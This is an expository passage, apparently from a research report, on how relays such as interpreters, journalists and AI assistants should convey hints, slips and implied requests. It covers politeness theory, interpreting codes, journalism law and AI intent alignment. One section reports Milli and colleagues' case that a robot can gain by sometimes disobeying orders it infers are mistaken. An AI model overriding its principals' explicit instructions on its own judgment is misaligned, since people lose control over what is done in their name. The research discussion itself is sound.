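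In Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's politeness theory, as Pinker and colleagues describe it, people try to protect each other's *face*, meaning their esteem and autonomy. Speakers do this by showing sympathy ("positive politeness") and deference ("negative politeness"), or by going "off the record" and leaving the hearer to work out the point. Someone who says "If you could pass the guacamole, that would be awesome" gets the guacamole without giving an order. A diner who tells a head waiter "I was hoping you might have a cancellation" may be offering money for a table, but if the waiter isn't interested, both can act as if the diner had only asked about a table.

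This still leaves hints that both people understand. Pinker and colleagues imagine Harry asking Sally up to see his etchings. Sally knows what he wants and says no, but she can wonder whether Harry thinks she missed the hint, and he can wonder whether she thinks he missed her refusal, so they can go on as friends. If he had asked her up for sex, each would know that the other knew, and so on without end. Philosophers and economists call this *common knowledge*. Pinker and colleagues suggest that common knowledge forces people to change their relationship in a way that two private, confident guesses don't.

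Pinker and colleagues also suggest that people expect plain statements to travel intact along a chain of gossip, while a hint depends on tone, setting and what came before. A relay is a link in such a chain. If it repeats a hint without the setting, the hint may be lost, and if it states the hint outright, the next person may take it as certain. The 2008 paper offers these ideas as predictions and doesn't test them.

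### How firmly people hold speakers to a hint

A speaker can take back a hint without contradicting herself, but her listener may not believe her. *Saying, presupposing and implicating* (Mazzarella, Reinecke and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with an example adapted from Grice. Mary fears that her husband is having an affair, and her friend Susy tells her she saw him at the cinema with a woman. Susy knew the woman was his sister. The hint is cancellable, because Susy can say without contradiction that she never meant to suggest an affair, but it is hardly deniable, because Mary is unlikely to believe her.

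Mazzarella and colleagues tested whether people forgive a false hint more readily than a false statement. In one of their four stories, you need a projector for a presentation and ask your team why it isn't in the room. Adam replies that Louis removed it and that it is at the central office. Joe replies only that Louis gave a presentation at the central office yesterday. In fact, someone had misplaced the projector, and Louis had used a different one. Participants then chose which colleague to give a demeaning task and which to ask for advice about kindergartens.

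Of 41 people who compared a speaker who hinted at a claim with one who stated it, 73% preferred to take advice from the one who hinted. In a repeat with 50 people, 70% did. The results include only participants who agreed that the speaker meant the hint, so those who preferred the hinting speaker weren't excusing a misunderstanding. Neither study found a significant difference in which speaker people punished, with 37% picking the hinting speaker in the first and 50% in the second.

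Participants had to choose between two people, so the 73% measures how many leaned towards the hinting speaker but not how strongly. Joe's actual words were also true, since Louis did give the presentation, and that may be enough to decide a choice between two otherwise equally unhelpful colleagues.

Bonalumi, Scott-Phillips and colleagues (2020), in *Commitment and communication*, found much less difference for promises. In one story, Andrea asks Jen to check the English in her thesis, which is due in three days. Jen answers, "I have some free time tomorrow," and returns it a day after the deadline. A second group read a version in which Jen explicitly promises to read it the next day, and a third group read that version with the deadline two weeks away. Everyone rated, from 0 to 5, whether Jen owed an apology, whether they would rely on her in future and whether she had failed to live up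 to her promise.

Three studies, with 255, 294 and 310 people, used six stories of this kind. The researchers found no significant difference in any of them in people's willingness to rely on the speaker after a fully explicit promise and after one that left something unstated. People thought breaking the explicit promise called for an apology more in only one story, about fetching umbrellas. The wording mattered most when people judged whether the speaker had broken a *promise*. In three of the six stories, they were more inclined to say so if the wording was explicit. Whether the other person was depending on the promise mattered more often. In five of the six stories, people judged a broken explicit promise more leniently if nobody had needed it kept.

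The two papers don't necessarily conflict. Mazzarella and colleagues asked people to compare two speakers side by side, while each of Bonalumi and colleagues' participants judged only one version, which makes small differences harder to find. A mistaken claim about a projector is also a different kind of failure from a broken promise. Together, the experiments suggest that a sender is often already answerable for a hint, and somewhat more so when a relay states it outright.

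Passing on a hint as a statement also changes who infers its meaning. Hall and Mazzarella (2023) report that some theorists think speakers are less responsible for implicatures because hearers work them out and so share the responsibility. If a relay works out the hint and passes on the conclusion as the sender's statement, the recipient has inferred nothing and has no reason to share the responsibility.

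The difference can be much larger in formal settings. Bonalumi and colleagues cite the US case *Bronston v. United States* (1973), in which a lawyer asked Mr Bronston whether he had ever had a personal account in a Swiss bank. He answered truthfully that his company had had one for about six months, which falsely implied that he had never had one himself. The perjury case against him failed because the legal test was what he had said. Relaying his answer as "He said he never had a Swiss account" would have conveyed what he implied but attributed to him a lie he hadn't told. Courts guard against such changes with rules that stop interpreters from softening or sharpening testimony.

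### "It's getting cold in the flat"

A tenant asks an AI assistant to tell her landlord that "it's getting cold in the flat". The assistant writes to him, "She demands that you fix the heating." Even if it has guessed correctly that she wants the heating fixed, its message adds a good deal to what she said.

| Words in the message | What they add |
|---|---|
| "She demands" | A request, and a claim that she is entitled to insist on it |
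| "that you" | The landlord is the person who has to act |
| "fix" | Something is broken, and a repair is the remedy |
| "the heating" | The heating is the cause, and not, say, a draughty window |

The message also leaves out the only thing she said, that the flat is cold and getting colder, which would have shown the landlord how urgent the problem was.

Some of these additions match what she wanted, but they still commit her to more than she said. Asking the landlord to "fix" the heating takes it for granted that the heating is broken. Mazzarella and colleagues also tested speakers who took a false claim for granted, in one story by using the verb "repair", and found that people trusted them no more than speakers who stated it. If the landlord finds that someone set the timer wrongly, the complaint made in the tenant's name is false, though her own remark would still have been true.

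"Demands" is wrong even though the assistant understood what the tenant wanted. Davidson extends his account to verbs like "asserted", which report how someone spoke as well as what they said, and the tenant didn't speak as if she were making a demand. Cappelen and Lepore's looser standard might allow "She said she wants the heating fixed", but a mild remark about the temperature doesn't support anything stronger. The reported demand also commits the tenant rather than the assistant. The research project *Commitments in Communication* describes how journalists and politicians introduce a claim by attributing it to someone else, which reduces their own commitment to it. The assistant has done the same by attributing a demand to the tenant, presumably without meaning to.

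There are good reasons to state the request in some form. The landlord can't hear the tenant's voice or see her coat, and he might take a text about the cold in December for small talk. If she wanted him to understand that the heating needs repair, a word-for-word message that leaves him unaware of it doesn't achieve that. A plain request also puts her in a stronger position if he later says she never asked. And if Bonalumi and colleagues are right that people generally hold speakers to what they mean, she may lose little by having the request stated.

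But the tenant could have asked for a repair and didn't. She might be behind with the rent and reluctant to make demands, or she might want her landlord to offer so that neither of them has to think of it as a complaint. If so, she intended him to learn about the problem without her asking. He can ignore a remark about the cold without refusing her anything, but if he ignores a demand, they both know he has refused. An assistant that asks on her behalf tells him about the problem, as she intended, but goes against her intention not to ask.

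The second argument is stronger when the sender had a plain alternative and a reason to avoid it, and weaker when she hinted out of habit or was speaking a second language and used the phrase she knew. A plain request may be a true report of her remark, as the first argument shows, but it can still take away something she was trying to keep. If the assistant has to put the request into words, "She says it's getting cold in the flat and would be grateful if you could have a look" does less damage, because it adds a request without making a demand or saying what the cause is.

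### When the relay may have no intentions of its own

The discussion so far assumes that the assistant's message means something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a message written by a language model does not. In their view, words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions, which language models lack.

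In "A bat is stuck in the window", the bat could be an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and the speaker's intention determines which. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to all words, because any string of letters could belong to many possible languages and a speaker has to adopt the conventions of one. Language models break text into fragments that needn't be words, turn these into numbers and learn to predict the next fragment. A reader who finds meaning in the result is pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call this *ersatz* meaning, and accept that people can still learn true things from it.

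The argument doesn't apply to a relay that repeats the sender's words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's book *Silent Spring* is meaningful, because the copier preserves what she wrote. An assistant that forwards "It's getting cold in the flat" unchanged preserves the sender's words in much the same way. They also describe a human relay, Sita, who overhears a sentence about a bat without knowing which kind of bat the speaker meant. When she reports, "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window," the original speaker's intention determines what she has reported. They don't think a model could do this, because they believe deferring to another speaker also requires an intention.

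But unlike a copy, the restatement "She demands that you fix the heating" keeps almost none of the tenant's words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that if someone copied out *Silent Spring* so carelessly that it no longer reflected Carson's intentions, it would lose its original meaning. If they are right, the landlord would be finding ersatz meaning in the restatement and attributing that meaning to the tenant.

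One reply is that a relayed message does have a communicative intention behind it, the sender's. If the tenant reads and sends a draft asking the landlord to repair the heating, the words become hers, just as a letter drafted by a secretary becomes the manager's when the manager signs it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye leave some room for this when they set aside outputs that piggyback on a user's prompt. If the tenant never sees the draft, her intention supports only the parts that match what she wanted to convey, which doesn't include "demands". But the same is true of a human relay. If an interpreter turns her remark into a demand, the demand is the interpreter's rather than hers, even though the interpreter has intentions.

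A model starts with the same numbers for "bat" whichever kind of bat is involved, but its later layers adjust them to the surrounding text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's claim that a model encodes both kinds in the same way is therefore true only of the starting numbers. In Kwon's experiments, the model's internal states also differed according to what the sender wanted. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that carrying information about a meaning isn't the same as intending it, and Kwon's results don't settle that. The landlord will respond to the demand even if it has no meaning in their sense, and the tenant will have to deal with his reply.

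## How closely interpreters and journalists keep to the words

Interpreters and journalists work under rules about how far they can depart from a speaker's words. If the tenant's "It's getting cold in the flat" came up in a trial, a court interpreter would have to say that the flat was getting cold and nothing more. A conference interpreter could make her point a little plainer. A reporter could write that she wanted the heating fixed, if that was clearly her point, but couldn't put those words in quotation marks. The rules differ mainly because recipients use the messages for different purposes, and because only some of these professionals can stop to ask the speaker what they meant.

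### Courts

Courts in the United States have some of the strictest rules. Canon 1 of Iowa's *Code of Professional Conduct for Court Interpreters and Translators*, as amended through December 2024, requires interpreters to give the closest natural equivalent of a message "without altering, omitting, or adding anything to the meaning". The comment on the canon rejects word-for-word versions that distort the meaning, so an interpreter who hears a Spanish idiom should look for English words with the same sense. But the interpreter must also keep the speaker's ambiguities and level of language, and must interpret everything the speaker says, including misstatements and obscene, rambling or irrelevant answers.

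Indiana Courts' *Interpreter Code of Conduct and Procedure & Disciplinary Process* (2021) does not allow interpreters to "tone down, improve, summarize, or edit any statements". They can't simplify a lawyer's question for a witness who seems not to understand it, though the witness can ask for an explanation through the interpreter. They may never infer an answer or correct an error in testimony, however obvious. If a lawyer asks a witness to clarify an earlier answer about a direction, the interpreter must put the question to the witness, even if the interpreter is sure what the witness meant.

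Court interpreters should also keep mistakes in the questions. If a lawyer asks where a witness was on "Thursday the 11th", and the 11th was a Friday, the witness should hear the same mistake an English-speaking witness would, even if the lawyer just misread a calendar.

The codes also appeal to this comparison with English speakers. A code published by Fairfax County, Virginia, aims to put people with limited English in the same position as people who face no language barrier. The model code in *Court Interpretation*, a guide for state courts from the National Center for State Courts, says they should understand as much as an English speaker with the same education and intelligence. Such a speaker may not understand everything, so an interpreter who simplified the questions would give the witness help that other witnesses don't get.

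Testimony is also evidence, and the court has to judge the person who gives it. A witness who says Thursday in the morning and Friday in the afternoon may be lying, confused or tired, and a lawyer can ask about it only if both answers reach the court. If the interpreter changed the first answer to Friday, nobody who spoke only English would know about the contradiction. Crude language and evasive replies matter for the same reason. When an answer doesn't address the question, Indiana's interpreters pass it on and leave the judge and lawyers to argue about whether it is admissible. The perjury case against Mr Bronston depended on what he had literally said, and if he had testified through an interpreter, the English words on the record would have been the interpreter's.

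Court interpreters can keep to such strict rules partly because they don't have to settle their doubts alone. In Indiana, an interpreter who doesn't understand a word tells the court, and the judge can order the speaker to explain, rephrase or repeat it. Interpreters also have to tell the court when a lawyer's phrase may become ambiguous in translation. They say "I" when speaking for the witness and "the interpreter" when speaking for themselves, so the record shows who said what. They correct their own mistakes on the record. If someone else alleges a mistake during a jury trial, the lawyers take it up with the judge out of the jury's hearing, and the judge can consult the interpreter and other experts before ruling.

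The rules are harder to follow than they sound. Indiana forbids paraphrasing, but its commentary also rejects literal versions that distort the meaning, so an interpreter has to reword without paraphrasing. As Jakobson's Russian examples showed, a language can also force a translator to specify something the speaker left open. In the worst cases, the codes have the interpreter ask the judge's permission to explain that a term has no direct equivalent, but they leave smaller choices to the interpreter.

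### Conferences

Conference interpreters have more freedom. *Toward Machine Interpreting* (Sperber, de Seyssel and colleagues, 2025) reviews the literature on human interpreting to find what speech translation software lacks. It relies heavily on a 2002 book by the conference interpreter Roderick Jones, whose general rule is that interpreters should say what the speaker would have said if fluent in the other language. Jones accepts that this can mean departing from the speaker's words, and writes that interpreters "must betray" speakers to be faithful to them.

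Jones's advice on slips is nearly the opposite of Iowa's rule. He recommends that interpreters not translate a slip literally, because listeners may think the interpreter made the mistake and stop trusting the interpretation. He says interpreters should either correct the slip silently or say that they are unsure, without embarrassing the speaker. Sperber and colleagues give the example of changing "million" to "billion" when the context makes the right figure clear. In another of their examples, a speaker says how exciting it is to be in Paris and then praises Aachen as a nice city, and the interpreter praises Paris instead.

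Jones's reason mostly concerns the interpreter's reputation. Voicing doubt would protect that just as well as a silent correction, and with less risk, since listeners can still ask the speaker which figure is right. But at a conference, silent correction also takes no extra time and spares the speaker an awkward moment in front of a large audience that came for the argument and won't examine each word as a jury might.

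Jones doesn't extend this freedom to what the speaker meant to say, so interpreters have to keep deliberate rudeness, bad arguments and dishonesty as they are. They can sometimes tone down a rude remark, but only if the speaker regrets it immediately, which makes it a kind of slip. However, an interpreter may be unable to tell a slip from a lie. Suppose a minister says a project will cost 90 million when it will cost 90 billion. Jones's rules call for the interpreter to correct the figure if the minister misspoke, but to leave it if the minister was lying.

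Conference interpreters may also depart from the words when a speaker hints. Sperber and colleagues illustrate this with the same exchange as Alan and Barb's, about a party and having to work. Their interpreter makes the implied answer explicit by turning "I have to work" into "No, I have to work". This is useful if a listener from another culture might miss the hint. But the added "No" is a refusal, which Barb would have to take back if she went on to say that she is coming anyway. Adding it also fits Jones's general rule poorly, since Barb could have hinted in the other language too if she were fluent in it.

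When interpreters are unsure what they heard or understood, Jones gives them a sequence to follow:

1. Aim for a complete and accurate version.
2. If a minor detail is uncertain, simplify it or make it more general.
3. If something important is uncertain, ask the speaker. This is mostly possible in *consecutive* interpreting, where the speaker and the interpreter take turns.
4. If asking isn't possible, admit that part of the message is missing.
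5. If this happens too often because of poor conditions, such as bad sound, warn the audience, or refuse to go on until the conditions improve.

The sequence doesn't include guessing, but its second step still changes the message silently. Interpreters who are short of time may say "electrical appliances" for "spin dryer, cooker, and vacuum cleaner", and listeners can't tell that the speaker was more specific. That does little harm if the speech is about household energy use. An assistant could treat the manager's deadline the same way and tell Priya to send the report "by the end of that week", which is consistent with both Thursday the 10th and Friday the 11th. But the message is mainly about the date, so the assistant should go to the third step and ask.

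Sperber and colleagues acknowledge that interpreting scholars disagree on how readily interpreters should correct a speaker's mistakes. Their paper draws mainly on writing about conferences and leaves aside most work on interpreted conversations, such as Alisa's interview with the Swedish police. Fantinuoli (2026), in *Bridging the Usability Gap*, is more relaxed than Jones about rudeness. He describes the silent correction of slips as routine for professionals and adds that interpreters can diplomatically moderate hostile remarks while preserving what the speaker was trying to communicate. However, moderating a remark might lose part of the intended message if the speaker meant to be hostile.

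### Health care

In a hospital, a patient and a clinician have to understand each other well enough to make decisions, and an interpreter's mistake can harm the patient. Both take part in the conversation, and the interpreter can pause it at almost any point. The main US guidance comes from the National Council on Interpreting in Health Care (NCIHC).

NCIHC's *National Standards of Practice for Interpreters in Health Care* (2005) are close to the court rules on accuracy. Their stated objective is for each party to "know precisely what each speaker has said". Interpreters convey everything without adding, omitting or substituting, even if it seems redundant, irrelevant or rude. They also keep the speaker's register. If a doctor uses a medical term the patient may not know, the interpreter doesn't replace it with a simpler explanation unless the patient's language has no equivalent. The interpreter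 can instead ask the doctor to put it more simply, so that the doctor decides what to leave out.

The standards give interpreters more room to step in than court codes do, as long as they do it openly. An interpreter who doesn't understand something says so to everyone present, then asks for an explanation. Interpreters also alert both parties to significant cultural misunderstandings. For example, if a clinician tells a patient who is fasting for religious reasons to take a pill, the interpreter may point out the conflict. By contrast, a court interpreter in Indiana who thinks a concept will confuse a witness tells the court, which decides what to do.

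NCIHC has been revising this guidance. Its *Introduction to the Revised Code* describes a move away from strict rules towards judging which action will have the best outcome in a particular encounter. In its *Accuracy And Completeness*, the aim changes from letting people know precisely what each speaker said to making communication possible between people who don't share a language or culture.

Even so, the draft doesn't let interpreters replace a speaker's words with their own reading. NCIHC's *Prompts and Examples* repeats the ban on adding, omitting and substituting, but applies it to ideas, and then tells interpreters to "identify and honor" what the speaker is trying to communicate, including tone, irony and uncertainty. Interpreters are supposed to find out what a speaker means by asking. In one scenario, a clinician tells a family that a dying patient will have "comfort measures only".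 The phrase could mean stopping treatment aimed at a cure, starting hospice care or concentrating on pain relief, so the interpreter asks which before saying anything to the family.

Under the draft, an interpreter who notices a misunderstanding between the participants first watches whether they are sorting it out themselves. If they aren't making progress, the interpreter can alert them to the problem or ask a question that brings out the missing information, but should let them clear up misunderstandings directly "rather than resolving them on their behalf". When one participant asks a question, the interpreter passes it to the other instead of answering. In the police interview, Ilona instead told the officer what Alisa had meant without asking Alisa.

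If an interpreter suspects that someone speaking a second language has said the wrong thing, the draft advises repeating the message back to the speaker, who can then confirm or correct it. Suppose a patient from Spain tells the doctor in English that she is constipated. The Spanish word *constipada* means that she has a cold. Jones's rule on slips would let an interpreter who noticed this tell the doctor about the cold straight away. Under the draft, the interpreter would first tell the patient in Spanish what she had just said. This takes a few seconds but protects a patient who really is constipated.

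Two of the reasons behind the draft can conflict. NCIHC's *Core Values* includes *communicative autonomy*, the right of patients to say what they want to say in their own way. It also treats ignoring a known misunderstanding as a form of harm. An interpreter who silently fixes the problem overrides the patient's autonomy, but one who stays silent lets the misunderstanding continue. Telling the participants about the problem respects both principles, which is why so many of the draft's examples involve asking or alerting someone.

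The 2005 standards still apply. In its *National Code of Ethics for Interpreters in Health Care (Revision Draft)*, NCIHC thanks interpreters for feedback that will shape the final version, which it had not announced on its home page by early December 2026. The course provider InterpreterEd says the revised code was released in fall 2025, but this probably refers to the draft. CHIA, the Californian association of health care interpreters, wrote in its notice for an August 2026 training day that the group responsible was still working on the revision.

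### Journalism

Newspaper readers usually can't question the speaker, and they take quotation marks to mean that the speaker used those words. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), the US Supreme Court considered how far a journalist can change quoted words. The journalist Janet Malcolm had interviewed the psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson, who had lost his job at the Sigmund Freud Archives, and *The New Yorker* published her profile of him in 1983. Masson sued for libel, alleging that she had made up several damaging quotations.

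In the best known of these, Masson described himself as an "intellectual gigolo", someone whose company senior analysts enjoyed but wouldn't be seen with in public. The phrase wasn't on Malcolm's tapes. On tape, Masson had said that they liked him when alone with him in their living room, but that he was too junior for them to be "caught dead with". Malcolm maintained that he had used the phrase in a conversation she hadn't recorded. Because the case hadn't yet gone to trial, the Court had to assume that Masson was telling the truth.

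An appeals court had sided with Malcolm, reasoning that even an invented quotation was protected if it was a rational interpretation of something ambiguous that the speaker had really said. This would have allowed journalists to present their own reading of a remark as the remark itself, as the assistant did with the tenant. The Supreme Court rejected the idea because readers treat a quotation as the speaker's own account, and are more likely to believe damaging things that people seem to have said about themselves.

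The Court also rejected Masson's proposal that any change beyond correcting grammar or syntax should count as a falsehood. Journalists often work from notes, and nearly all tidy up speech to some extent. The Court held that deliberately altering a quotation amounts to knowing falsehood only if it causes "a material change in the meaning conveyed by the statement". That meaning includes what the speaker's manner of expression conveys. Masson had said on tape that he changed his middle name because he "just liked" the new one, and Malcolm quoted him as saying that it sounded better. The Court considered this difference immaterial, but thought a jury could find that "intellectual gigolo" changed the meaning. A jury found in Malcolm's favour in 1994.

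The ruling covers only libel, so a harmless invented quotation could pass the Court's test. Newsrooms generally have stricter rules. The Associated Press tells its journalists not to alter quotations, even to correct grammar or word choice. They can paraphrase an unclear quotation, but should leave it out if they can't do so accurately. *The New York Times* also forbids cleaning up quotations and has its writers paraphrase without quotation marks instead.

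A reporter can replace a speaker's words as long as readers can see that the new words are the reporter's. Leaving out quotation marks shows readers that the wording has changed, but it doesn't fully mark the substitution, because they still don't know what the speaker originally said or whether the reporter had any doubt about it.

### The four sets of rules applied to one message

Each of these rules can be applied to the manager's "Tell Priya I need the report by Thursday the 11th", though none was written for office messages. The table shows what a relay following each rule would do with the four kinds of substitution. The health care column combines NCIHC's existing standards with its draft.

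| Possible change | Court interpreter | Conference interpreter | Health care interpreter | Newspaper reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the slip: "Friday the 11th" | Keeps the mismatch, and lets others ask about it | Corrects it if the right date is clear, and otherwise voices doubt | Repeats the date back to the manager to confirm it | Keeps the original words in any quotation, and asks the manager before paraphrasing |
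| Fill the gap: "the quarterly sales report" | Says "the report" | Can add a short explanation if listeners need it | Says "the report", or openly asks which one | Can add it outside the quotation marks, if sure |
| Spell out the hint: "please don't be late this time" | Leaves it out | Can make an implied point explicit, but this one is a guess | Conveys the stress on "need", and steps in only if Priya seems to misunderstand | Can't attribute it to the manager |
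| Soften the tone: "Could you possibly..." | Keeps the manager's tone | Keeps it, unless the manager regrets it at once | Keeps the manager's level of politeness | Keeps the original words in any quotation |

Of the four, only the conference interpreter can correct the slip silently, and only if the right date is clear. It isn't clear here, so the conference interpreter would have to express doubt, and none of the four would send Priya a message that confidently states a new date.

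The court rules can be strict because the judge and lawyers are there to question the witness. Priya isn't cross-examining her manager, so an assistant that followed those rules would pass on a mismatch she might not notice. The assistant is in a position more like the health care interpreter's, because the manager is probably easy to reach and Priya is going to act on the date.

### Silent correction by a machine

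Even if silent correction is acceptable from a conference interpreter, it may not be from software. Sperber and colleagues raise this question without answering it. They suggest that most users might want small, unintended mistakes corrected silently only by a human, or might accept corrections from a machine only if a screen showed the change. They call for user studies, but warn that people may not know what they need. In a 1994 study by Miriam Shlesinger, listeners expressed no particular preference for natural intonation from interpreters, but it noticeably improved their results on comprehension tests.

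A conference interpreter has one voice and a few seconds, so explaining each correction would mean missing the next sentence. Software can show the original words on a screen while it speaks the corrected ones, as Sperber and colleagues point out when they discuss what machines can do that interpreters can't. There is therefore much less reason for software to correct anything silently, and even less for an assistant that sends text messages, since it can put the original words in the same message.

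Fantinuoli's paper, from June 2026, is about what machine interpreters should do when they are unsure. He writes that current systems typically choose the most probable output and deliver it fluently, with nothing to show the listener that there was any doubt. He considers this a safety problem in medical and legal settings. His proposal has three parts:

- *Agency* means that the system looks out for signs of trouble, weighs the risk of a mistake against the cost of a delay, and decides whether to carry on, hedge, leave something out or ask.
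- *Grounding* means that it keeps track of the earlier conversation and of what is happening around it, so that it can work out what "this proposal" refers to, for example.
- *Experience* means that it learns from the conversations it interprets. For a relay, this could include learning how often a particular manager mixes up dates.

To illustrate agency, Fantinuoli gives a sample instruction for a language model. If the system's confidence in its speech recognition falls below 0.75, or its estimate of the translation's quality falls below 0.6, it should paraphrase cautiously and add a short hedge such as "approximately", or else omit the uncertain part. He presents this as a proof of concept and says the thresholds would need calibrating for each use. He doesn't test the instruction or the wider proposal, and he leaves open whether a useful system needs all three parts.

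With either of the instruction's two remedies, listeners don't learn that the system may have misheard. If a doctor says "15 milligrams" and the system has low confidence in what it heard, "approximately 15 milligrams" makes the doctor sound vague about the dose. Leaving the number out hides the problem completely. Jones would have the interpreter ask about something this important, or admit to having missed it. Fantinuoli also lists asking as an option for an agentic system, but the sample instruction doesn't include it.

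The thresholds would also miss many slips, because they measure how well the system recognized and translated the words. "Thursday the 11th" would probably score highly on both, since it is easy to recognize and translate. To detect the mistake, the system would have to check the date against a calendar, which is closer to what Fantinuoli means by grounding.

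## Literal and intended instructions to AI systems

Interpreters' codes govern how to pass on what somebody said. AI developers have mostly argued about a related question, which is whether a machine should do what its user says or what the user means. Most now answer that it should do what the user means, within limits. That doesn't imply that an assistant should also relay what the user meant, because carrying out an instruction and delivering a message are different jobs.

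### Do What I Mean

The computer scientist Warren Teitelman gave the idea its name in the late 1960s. His program DWIM, short for "Do What I Mean", corrected errors for people programming in Lisp. When the computer didn't recognise a word, DWIM compared it with words the programmer had been using and substituted a close match. It could also treat a stray 8 or 9 as a bracket typed without the shift key, because Lisp uses many brackets and they shared keys with those digits on the keyboards of the day.

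DWIM usually showed its corrections. Someone who typed PRETTYPRNT would see "=PRETTYPRINT" underneath. Programmers could choose between a cautious setting, in which DWIM asked before changing anything, and a trusting one, in which it made many corrections without asking.

According to the Jargon File, a long-running glossary of programmers' slang, Teitelman built DWIM around his own typing mistakes, and it often miscorrected other people's. Some users claimed that the letters stood for "Damn Warren's Infernal Machine". In the glossary's best-known story about DWIM, a programmer at Xerox's research centre typed "delete *$" to remove backup files, whose names ended in a dollar sign. There were none, so a DWIM feature interpreted the command as "delete *", displayed a message saying so, and began deleting everything on the disk. The programmer stopped it after losing about half a dozen files.

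The story may be embellished, but it is a good example of an unnecessary correction. The command made sense as typed, and with no backup files on the disk, the right response was to delete nothing. DWIM announced its guess, which makes this a marked substitution in this report's terms. The announcement helped only because the programmer was at the keyboard and could interrupt, which a manager who has dictated a message and put the phone away can't do.

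### What the AI should aim at

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, gave the modern version of the idea in *Clarifying "AI alignment"* (2018). He calls an AI aligned with a person H if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". Researchers often call this *intent alignment*. The definition requires the AI to try, but not to be competent. Christiano compares the AI to a human assistant who works hard to do what H wants but can still misunderstand an instruction or be wrong about H's preferences.

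By this definition, an assistant that guesses wrong and tells Priya "Thursday the 10th" can still be aligned with the manager. Christiano expects an aligned AI to decide whether to ask by weighing how much the decision matters, how sure it is and how annoying the question would be. But his definition covers only the assistant's motive and doesn't specify what a well-motivated assistant should write.

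"What H wants" also has several meanings, which the philosopher Iason Gabriel, of Google DeepMind, distinguished in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). The table uses invented messages to apply his list to the tenant who asks an assistant to tell her landlord that "it's getting cold in the flat".

| What the AI follows | What that means | What the assistant might tell the landlord |
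|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What she told it to do | "It's getting cold in the flat." |
| Expressed intentions | What she meant by the instruction | She says it's getting cold, and would like him to look at the heating |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour shows she prefers | Only the remark about the cold, because she has never asked him for anything directly |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were rational and knew the facts | A request citing his duty to make repairs, which she doesn't know about |
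| Interests | What is objectively good for her | A demand for immediate repairs, whether or not she wants to make one |

Gabriel finds problems with all five targets. An AI that follows instructions too literally can give people what they asked for instead of what they wanted, as happened to King Midas. Intentions are a better guide, but people can intend things that are foolish or harmful. Behaviour can reveal bad habits as well as preferences, and an AI that acts on people's interests may override their choices. He adds a sixth target, moral values, and argues for principles that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse.

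For a relay, only the second row is about intended meaning. A warm flat is the outcome the tenant wants, not what she is trying to tell the landlord. An assistant that cites his legal duties may get the heating fixed sooner, and she might thank it, but it would be attributing to her an argument she had never thought of. The lower rows may be reasonable aims for an adviser, who could tell her about those duties and let her decide whether to mention them.

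### When it pays to disobey

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues put the case for following preferences over orders into mathematical form in *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (2017). In their model, a person knows what they want, and a robot doesn't. At each step the person gives an order, and the robot either obeys or does something else. The robot does well if the outcome suits the person's real preferences, whatever the order was. The person usually gives good orders but sometimes makes mistakes, and bad mistakes are rarer than small ones:

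P(order | preferences) ∝ exp(value of the order / β)

The person almost always gives the best order when β is close to zero, and gives close to random orders when it is large. The person is much like the speaker in the game with the three faces, who usually but not always picks the most helpful message. The robot works backwards from the orders to the person's preferences, as Bob worked backwards from Alice's words.

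A small invented example shows where the advantage comes from. Every week, a user tells an assistant to book one of two meeting rooms, and names the room they would really be happier with four times out of five. An assistant that always obeys gets the better room 80% of the time. An assistant that infers the preference has no advantage in the first week, because a single order makes the named room four times as likely to be the right one, and it obeys. By the third week it can go with whichever room the user has named more often, and the probability that this is the better room is

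0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

After five weeks it is about 94%. If the user has named the quiet room three times and then names the central one, the odds are still 16 to 1 in favour of the quiet room, and the assistant should book the quiet room despite the instruction.

Milli and colleagues proved that if a person's orders are sometimes mistaken, a robot that correctly infers the preferences behind them can do better than one that follows every order. The robot gains this advantage only by disobeying some of the time. If the orders are always right, disobeying has no benefit.

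All this assumes that the robot has the right model of the person. Suppose the user names the central room in the fourth week because a visitor needs step-free access, but the assistant's model includes only noise and distance. The assistant would be very confident that this order was a mistake, even though it was the only one with a special reason behind it. Milli and colleagues found in simulations that a robot whose model leaves out something the person cares about can do worse than a robot that simply obeys. Including irrelevant considerations does less damage, because the robot tends to obey more while it works out what matters.

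They also suggest treating early disobedience as a warning sign. A robot with a good model has little evidence against any order at first, so it should nearly always obey. If a robot would already disobey at that stage, its model is probably missing something, and it should fall back on doing as it is told. They conclude that robots should sometimes disobey but err on the side of obedience.

Much of this applies to a relay that has known a sender for years, such as an assistant that has seen a manager mix up weekdays dozens of times. It applies poorly to a stranger's first message, because the gains in the example come entirely from repetition. A message also often matters because it departs from the sender's usual pattern. If a manager who has always been patient about deadlines writes "this is the last time I'm asking", an assistant that relies on past messages would attribute the change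 to a bad mood and tone down the message.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document on how the company wants its models to behave. In the 27 October 2025 version, under a section on respecting "the letter and spirit of instructions", OpenAI (2025) tells the assistant to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording. The assistant can draw on the context, its background knowledge and the user's history. If the user seems to have made a mistake, such as leaving out a "not", the assistant should lean towards asking before doing anything that could have bad consequences. OpenAI lists sending emails among the side effects that call for care, so the advice applies to many relayed messages.

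The October 2025 version also limits how the assistant may act on its guesses. If a user is having trouble with a peer, the assistant can suggest ways to approach that person, but it must never message the peer on its own initiative. When an instruction is ambiguous, the assistant should generally assume that the user wants what an average, reasonable person would want, partly to avoid trivial questions. This is a sensible starting point for most tasks, but the assistant would misread the tenant if she was hinting because she was behind with the rent, since an average tenant with a cold flat wants the heating fixed and doesn't mind asking.

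On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values and made "faithfulness to human intent" the foundation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that as models become more capable, they need to "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive". The chain of command, which sets whose instructions take priority, is now part of a section on intent, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) describes the change as asking the model to grasp what people want instead of following their instructions word for word.

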